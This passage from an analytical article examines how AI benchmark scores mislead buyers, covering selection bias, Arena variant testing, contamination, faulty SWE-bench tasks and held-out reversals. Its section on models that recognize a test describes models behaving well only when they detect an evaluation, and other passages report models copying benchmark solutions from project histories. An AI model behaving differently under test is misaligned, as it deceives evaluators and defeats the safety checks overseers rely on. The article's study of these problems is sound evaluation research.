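| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 169 each | Remote Labor Index: about 21% each. Agents' Last Exam: 43.4% and 42.6% |
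| GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 | 169 and 166 | Epoch's tasks: 65% each. Real-SWE: Fable 5.1 first, GPT-6 Astra second |
| Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Roughly equal | Epoch's tasks: 82% and 65%. GDPx: GPT-6.2 Astra first |

The index best predicted results on work-like tests where the gap between models' index scores was largest. Fable 5.2 led Opus 5.5 by five points on the index and completed about twice as many freelance projects. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied on the index and had similar results on both work-like tests, differing by one task on Agents' Last Exam.

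The index was less useful for the other two pairs. GPT-6 Astra's three-point lead over Fable 5.1 disappeared on Epoch's tasks and reversed on private company code. The software version of the index had put Fable 5.1 ahead, so a company choosing a model for programming would have done better to consult that version. This is only one pair of models on ten tasks, but it suggests that a narrower index can be more useful to a buyer who needs a model for a narrow job.

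Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra tie on benchmarks, but Fable 5.2 leads by 17 points on Epoch's work. An employer with similar work who chose between them at random would lose 8.5 points on average compared with choosing Fable 5.2. GDPx ranks the two models the other way round, so neither is simply better at real work. Kan and colleagues also found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software engineering despite its overall lead, so the GDPx average may be a poor guide to choosing a model for that job.

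These tests also compare models in different harnesses. In July, the Remote Labor Index ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, each company's own coding agent. This comparison is useful to buyers who will use those products unchanged. The same model name can also refer to more than one system. For example, Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with a safety filter that passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the change lowered Fable 5's score on a software test by about 10 points, to 54.8%, and left its results on professional services tasks essentially unchanged.

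### What work-like tests leave out

A benchmark can use real projects and still omit much of the job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, February 2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, and APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law. The highest scores at the time were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Used as estimates of the share of office work AI could do, these scores would differ widely.

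Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score would not mean full automation, because the tasks are too self-contained. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the information each task requires, whereas an employee has to find it among many files and applications. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files, but nobody knows how closely the result resembles a real company's files.

All three benchmarks also give the model one fixed request and grade one final result. A real client may see the first design and ask for something else. Employees ask colleagues questions and know about company policies that the request doesn't mention. Two models could do equally well on complete instructions but differ greatly in how they handle a vague request or a change of plan. The benchmarks would not measure that difference, even though it affects which model a company should choose.

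Epoch's tests on its own tasks fill part of this gap, because the models had to find their way around a workspace knowing what a new employee would know. But they still had only one attempt and no one to consult. Testing the skills these tests leave out would require people to play the client and colleagues, which would cost more and make it harder to keep conditions equal across models.

### Code that passes its tests

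A program can run code and check the result, which makes software seem like the easiest work to grade. But the maintainers who decide which changes a project accepts also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions, and comes with its own documentation and tests.

In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but reviewers found none of it ready to merge into the projects without changes.

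METR published a larger study in March 2026. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. They also reviewed changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, which let METR correct for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

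The agents were from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human programmers, could not revise their work after a maintainer's comments. Newer agents may do better, but the study shows how far a pass rate can overstate the share of usable work.

If maintainers rejected the same fraction of every model's passing code, the ranking would stay the same, but it may change if the fractions differ. Suppose model X passes the tests on 70% of tasks and maintainers accept half of that code, while model Y passes on 64% and they accept 60% of it. X has the higher benchmark score, but Y produces usable code on 38% of tasks and X on 35%. A company can check whether the fractions differ by having its own engineers review a few dozen passing changes from each model without knowing which model wrote them.

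### Hours on benchmarks, minutes at work

METR also publishes a popular measure called the time horizon. It is how long a task would take a person if a model can complete it with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. OpenAI has released similar figures for how its staff use AI in their own research, and Google included similar figures in its description of Gemini 4 Argon.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with OpenAI's and Google's internal ones at 80% success. With the models matched as closely as possible, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models on September 1, Naam puts the benchmark-based horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons would then be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for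 Google.

The long horizons are estimates that Naam made by converting scores on Epoch's index into METR's units. The internal figures may also be short for reasons unrelated to task length. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks in the companies' data may have been impossible, for instance because nobody had the necessary information.

Even a modest share of impossible tasks can have a large effect. Suppose a model's chance of completing a possible task that takes a person *t* hours is

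*P* = 1 / (1 + *t*/8).

The model completes 8-hour tasks half the time and 2-hour tasks 80% of the time. If it cannot complete a share *q* of requests, whatever their length, its overall success rate is (1 − *q*)*P*, where *P* is its success rate on the rest.

| Impossible requests | Longest tasks with 80% success |
|---|---|
| None | 2 hours |
| 15% | 30 minutes |
| 19% | 6 minutes |
| 20% or more | None |

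The model is equally capable in every row. A horizon at 80% success can therefore be far shorter on messy work than on a clean benchmark, even if most of the work goes just as well. The short horizons are not wrong, because someone who hands over real requests, some of them impossible, will see the lower success rate.

Naam's ratios compare the performance of similar models in two environments, so they give a buyer almost no information about how different models rank. If real work shortened every model's horizon by a factor of 35, the ranking would stay the same. Testing whether the ranking holds would require giving several models the same internal tasks. The figures from OpenAI and Google can't be used to rank even those two companies' models, because their staff ask for different things.

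For some kinds of work, task length is a poor guide to difficulty, so a single time horizon cannot summarize how well models do it. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as the projects took people longer. Models finished in minutes some digital art and programming work that would have taken a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

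### Where benchmark progress did carry over

Models with higher benchmark scores have often been more useful, even when the absolute scores were misleading. Brand and Burnham compare the three work-like benchmarks with SWE-bench Verified, which covers only a small part of a programmer's job. By early 2026, coding agents had nevertheless sped up parts of that job considerably, and programmers were spending more time planning, delegating and checking. Brand and Burnham expected progress on the newer benchmarks to change other professions similarly, with AI assisting on separate tasks.

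Epoch's staff removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and they now partly automate that step in their daily work. Removing tasks that AI can already do keeps the average score down, so a model may stay at 65% on the remaining tasks while doing more of the staff's work.

The Remote Labor Index gives broader evidence. Its best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, and Fable 5.2 set records on both this index and Epoch's general index. Better harnesses helped, but Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in Anthropic's November results is too large to be explained by a lucky choice of projects.

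Forecasting progress from benchmark scores is easier than choosing between the current leading models, because models released a year apart differ far more than the current leaders do. An employer could reasonably have taken the rise in scores during 2026 as a sign that AI would soon handle more freelance projects. But the same scores gave no reason to prefer Fable 5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra for Epoch's work. Epoch found the difference only by grading each model's output.

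## What happens to a benchmark once systems are trained and chosen by it?

Developers use the same scores that buyers read to decide what to train a model on and which version to release. A published score then reflects those decisions as well as the model's ability. This inflates scores, and it can also change the ranking if some models gain more than others.

### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants of a model, each with a true score of 60%, and a test measures each with a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of *k* scores will on average be

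true score + *c<sub>k</sub>* × standard error,

where *c<sub>k</sub>* is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. A developer who publishes the best of ten will report about 63%, or 3 points too much, even though each test was fair.

If all developers do this, their scores rise together, but if only some do, the ranking becomes less accurate. A rival that submits one model with a true score of 62% would lose to the best of those ten variants about 68% of the time, compared with only 24% against a single variant.

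Testing many variants can also find a better one. If the variants' true scores and the noise each had a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer would be about 4.4 points above the average variant, and on average half of that lead would be real.

A leaderboard selects in the same way when it puts the highest score first, which can inflate that score. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the inflation by repeatedly drawing a smaller random set of a benchmark's tasks, ranking the models on it, and measuring how far the winner's score exceeded the same model's score on the full set. It then scaled the excess down to match the full number of tasks. Across 14 benchmarks, the top score was an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points too high.

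Among the 173 models scored on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, the two leaders tied at 79.2%, which the correction lowered to 78.3%. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. Xu and colleagues could not clearly separate the top 13 models.

The correction applies to a position on the leaderboard, so it lowers the leader's expected score but can't be used to pick a different leader. In a check that used half the tasks to rank models and the other half to rescore them, the correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

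### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Users of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, vote between answers from two anonymous models, and the site ranks models by the results. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had ten between January and March 2025. Developers did not have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped.

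To measure the benefit of choosing which score to publish, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlapped in both pairs, so the gaps could be due to chance, but a developer who can publish the higher score benefits even if they are.

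LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test variants, under a policy public since March 2024, and that large laboratories submitted more because they built more models. It also objected to a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* in which testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores themselves. That result is inconsistent with the paper's other figure, a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived.

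Even 11 points can change a model's rank. On this kind of scale, a model with a lead of *d* points wins 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>) of the votes, so an 11-point lead means winning under 52%. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model wins only 58% of votes against the 20th, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points. At that average spacing, an 11-point gain would move a model up nearly four places.

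Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, but Arena labels the released model's score preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. This corrects for lucky early votes, because the fresh votes measure only the model the developer has already chosen.

Fresh votes do not protect Arena's rankings from a developer who picks or trains a variant to suit its voters. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that the Llama 4 version Meta had submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the downloadable version separately. Users of that version could not rely on the customized model's rank.

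Publishing every score does not fully solve the problem either. Hays and colleagues proved that a developer can still gain by entering copies of one model publicly, because each copy is another chance to come first. Under their remedy, developers rank their own models. When the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores, so a copy that scores high by luck gains nothing. The method improves accuracy if developers rank their models honestly and correctly, and in simulations it also helped when they made some mistakes.

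### Seeing the test and practising for it

Contamination and practice on the test's type of task both raise scores, but the gains carry over differently to other questions.

| Source of a higher score | On fresh questions of the same type | On a different task that needs the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw the test items | Most of the gain disappears | Most of the gain disappears |
| The model practised the task type | The gain remains | Much of the gain may disappear |
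| The model's ability improved | The gain remains | The gain remains |

Researchers can check for contamination by testing models on new or reworded questions, and for practice effects by giving all models the same practice before the test, as train-before-test does. Both contamination and practice effects can change how models rank. Practice may make a model more useful to a buyer whose work resembles the test, but memorizing the answers does not.

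Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination in MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. A web search found close matches, with answers, for 13.8% of 513 questions. The researchers also hid a word or a wrong answer option in each question, asked six models to restore it, and flagged 72.5% of questions as memorized. The 72.5% figure is probably too high. They assumed that a model that had never seen a question would almost never guess the missing word, but a good language model can often infer a word from its context.

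Their third method was to reword 100 questions. One version used plain paraphrase, and the other also referred to key people or ideas indirectly.

| Model | Original (%) | Paraphrased (%) | Indirect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
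| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |

Indirect wording lowered scores by 7 points on average without changing the ranking of the six models, although Qwen's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 24.5 points to 9.4. Paraphrasing moved GPT-4o from fourth place to second. GPT-4o wrote the reworded questions, which may have helped it, and each score is based on 100 questions, so its standard error is up to 5 points. DeepSeek-R1's scores are close to what guessing would produce on four-option questions, which suggests a technical fault in its test. The experiment is better evidence that wording affects models unequally than that memorization explains their scores.

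Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, looked for contamination by having one copy of a model pass test questions to another, either as fully as possible or with parts deleted, rewritten and mixed with irrelevant text. Several models did better with the damaged questions, by differing amounts. The researchers suggest that fragments of a question can trigger a memory of it. But the damaged condition could combine several versions of a question, while the clean condition used only one, so some of the gain may come from one version supplying what another lacked.

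Singh and colleagues' experiment with Arena data is a clearer case of practice. They fine-tuned a model on a fixed amount of data and raised the share that came from Arena from 0% to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style questions with an AI judge, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena fairly objects that this does not show the same gain with human voters, but it does show that practice can greatly improve a score on one kind of test without a matching improvement elsewhere.

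Older evidence on repeated use of a test is more reassuring. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set, they found that years of competition on the same images had not noticeably favoured later models. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Contestants in these studies mostly learned about the test through their scores, and a score reveals very little about any one item. A language model may have been trained on the questions and answers themselves, so these findings are not reassuring about contamination.

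### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives a model a bug report from a real software project and asks it to fix the bug. The project's own tests, which the model cannot see, then grade the code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 problems, selected after three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark and urged others to do the same. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82.

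| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a detail that the task never mentions | 35.5% | The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a working repair with another function name fails |
| Tests check for extra features | 18.8% | The description covers one mathematical bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% fault rate applies to problems chosen because a strong model struggled with them. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the audit gives no fault rate for the 362 problems outside the chosen group.

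A model that failed all 82 faulty problems could score at most 83.6%. If every model failed them, the faults would lower scores without changing the models' ranking. But Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 98.2%, so it must pass at least 73 of them on average. A model may pass them by following the project's naming habits or by remembering the repair.

OpenAI found evidence that models had memorized parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned a setting that was introduced in a later version of the software and that the hidden tests required. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced details of some original fixes or problem descriptions, which shows that contamination affected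 models from all three companies. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered, so the evidence does not show whose scores gained most.

Faulty tests and contamination together can reverse a ranking. On a benchmark with 418 sound problems and 82 faulty ones, a model that solves 97% of the sound problems and has memorized solutions to 10% of the faulty ones would score 82.7%. A model that is worse at programming, solving 94% of the sound problems, would score 88.4% if it had memorized solutions to 60% of the faulty ones.

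Results on new tasks give some support to this concern. Mercor wrote 50 tasks in the style of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.6 Terra by 95.9% to 77.8% on the public tasks, but both score 78.7% on the new ones. The margin of error on the difference between their new scores is up to about 16 points, so Fable 5 may still be better, though probably by less than its public lead.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the tasks broken and human engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% were. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% unsolvable. Some of the faults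 OpenAI found raise scores, because weak tests accept incomplete repairs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### A reversal on held-out tasks

Mercor has also extended GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, and compares scores on 213 public tasks with scores on 132 held-out tasks of its own. These are the five models with the highest held-out scores.

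| Model | Public tasks (%) | Held-out tasks (%) | Public rank among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9 | 76.4 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.3 | 75.8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.5 | 70.9 | 4 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 87.0 | 70.0 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6 | 68.7 | 3 |

The model with the lowest public score has the highest score on the held-out tasks, and the Spearman correlation between public and held-out scores is −0.3. One explanation is that the other models gained more from contamination or practice on the public tasks, but several other explanations are at least as plausible.

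Noise could account for much of the reversal. The five public scores span only 2.4 points. If a model's score typically varied by 30 points from task to task, each public average would have a standard error of about 2 points. Gemini's held-out lead over Opus is only 0.6 points, so anyone who chose Opus for its public score would still have got almost the best held-out performance.

The list also includes only the top five models on the held-out tasks, and adding weaker models would probably raise the correlation.

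A drop from public to held-out scores is weak evidence of contamination by itself, because the two sets may differ in difficulty or in the kinds of work they cover. On Mercor's extension of Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test, GPT-5.6 Terra scores 70.7% on the new questions and 44.9% on the public ones. Contamination would raise the public score instead, so Mercor's new tasks can clearly differ in difficulty from the originals.

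Grading is another possible cause. According to Epoch AI, experts grading OpenAI's GDPval compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* instead specifies an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for the public tasks and does not describe how the extension is graded. Any bias in this judge towards Google's models should have helped Gemini 4 Argon on the public tasks, so it does not explain that model's low rank.

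An earlier list from Mercor is harder to dismiss as noise. Claude Fable 5 scored 78.6% on the public tasks, almost 6 points below any other listed model, but led the held-out tasks with 65.3%. Its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 8 points higher on the public tasks and 3.4 points higher on the held-out ones. Something about the public test evidently affected Fable 5 more than the other models. Fable 5 may have had less training on such tasks, but a technical problem or a quirk of the judge would produce the same pattern.

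Mercor sells evaluations, so it benefits if customers stop trusting public tests. It also sells training data, which could give its customers practice on tasks like the held-out ones. Neither fact shows that the results are wrong. A stronger test would have experts grade both sets of tasks under the same rules, and would include models from before GDPval's release in October 2025. If newer models improved much more over older ones on the public tasks than on the held-out tasks, contamination or practice would become the more likely explanation.

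### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. This matters most for safety evaluations, which developers use to predict how often a model will misbehave after release.

If models recognize that they are being tested, an evaluation can rank them in the wrong order as well as understate how often they misbehave. Suppose model A would misbehave in 4% of real tasks and model B in 6%. A recognizes 20% of tests and B recognizes 90%. Both behave perfectly in the tests they recognize and behave in the rest as they would in real tasks. A then misbehaves in 3.2% of its tests and B in 0.6%, so B appears about five times safer than A even though it is more dangerous in real use.

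Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to sort 1,000 conversations and agent records from 61 datasets into tests and real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The result shows that models could recognize tests when asked, but not that they would raise the question themselves or act on the answer.

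To find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, researchers can give it the same task with and without signs of a test, such as an implausibly convenient temptation. They can also make the setting look real by building evaluations from past conversations with users. They remove personal details, cut each conversation off before one of the original model's replies, and have the new model write that reply instead.

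This approach has drawbacks too. Users may not want developers to reuse their conversations, even without names. Old records contain few of the rare disasters that safety evaluations most need to predict. If the task requires tools, researchers have to simulate the tools' responses, and an odd response could reveal that the conversation is a test.

### What the remedies cost

Retesting the winner is the easiest way to correct for the bias that comes from picking the highest score. If the support company tries ten prompts on one set of customer messages, it should test the top scorer once more, on messages it has not used. The second test gives an unbiased estimate of how that prompt performs on similar messages, though it doesn't guarantee that the prompt is the best of the ten.

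Hidden tests make contamination less likely, but they do not stop selection. Xu and colleagues point out that the highest score on a private benchmark is still partly luck. Outsiders also cannot check a hidden test for faulty tasks, the way independent auditors checked SWE-Bench Pro, so they have to trust whoever keeps it. A hidden test can also be too small to rank systems well, as in the 149-team competition, which had 11 hidden tasks.

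Fresh tasks remove the advantage of having seen old questions, but experts must be paid to write them. They also make scores from different years hard to compare, unless someone runs old models on the new tasks. New benchmarks can also disagree with each other. Luu, in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, notes that DeepSWE, a recent coding test, puts OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 level with Anthropic's newer Fable 5. Senior SWE-Bench puts Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 ahead of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Luu found almost nothing in DeepSWE's 113 tasks that resembled Luu's own programming, so it helped little that the tasks were new.

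Audits take a lot of skilled work, and OpenAI's two audits of coding benchmarks required more than 800 and about 1,400 reviews by engineers. Software can narrow the search, but the resulting figures can be misread. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives an invalid-question rate of 42% for GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Its chart labels the figure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the 50 questions that a program found most suspicious. If so, reviewers confirmed faults in 21 questions, and the rate for the whole test could be far lower.

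Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail listing what reviewers removed, what hidden requirements the tests contain, and how models score on the cleaner tasks alone. OpenAI published the conclusions of its audits but not a label for each task, so nobody else can recalculate the rankings without the broken tasks. Publishing the labels would let others check the audits, but it would also show developers which tasks still count.

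A retirement date would stop buyers from relying on a benchmark for years after it is no longer useful. But a fixed date may discard a test that still works or keep one that has already failed, and every replacement interrupts the record of progress. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro for only five months. Benchmark owners could instead set conditions in advance, such as retiring a test when the best scores exceed what a system could earn from its valid tasks alone, or when new tasks of the same kind repeatedly rank systems in a different order. They would have to keep paying for audits and new tasks to know when either had happened.
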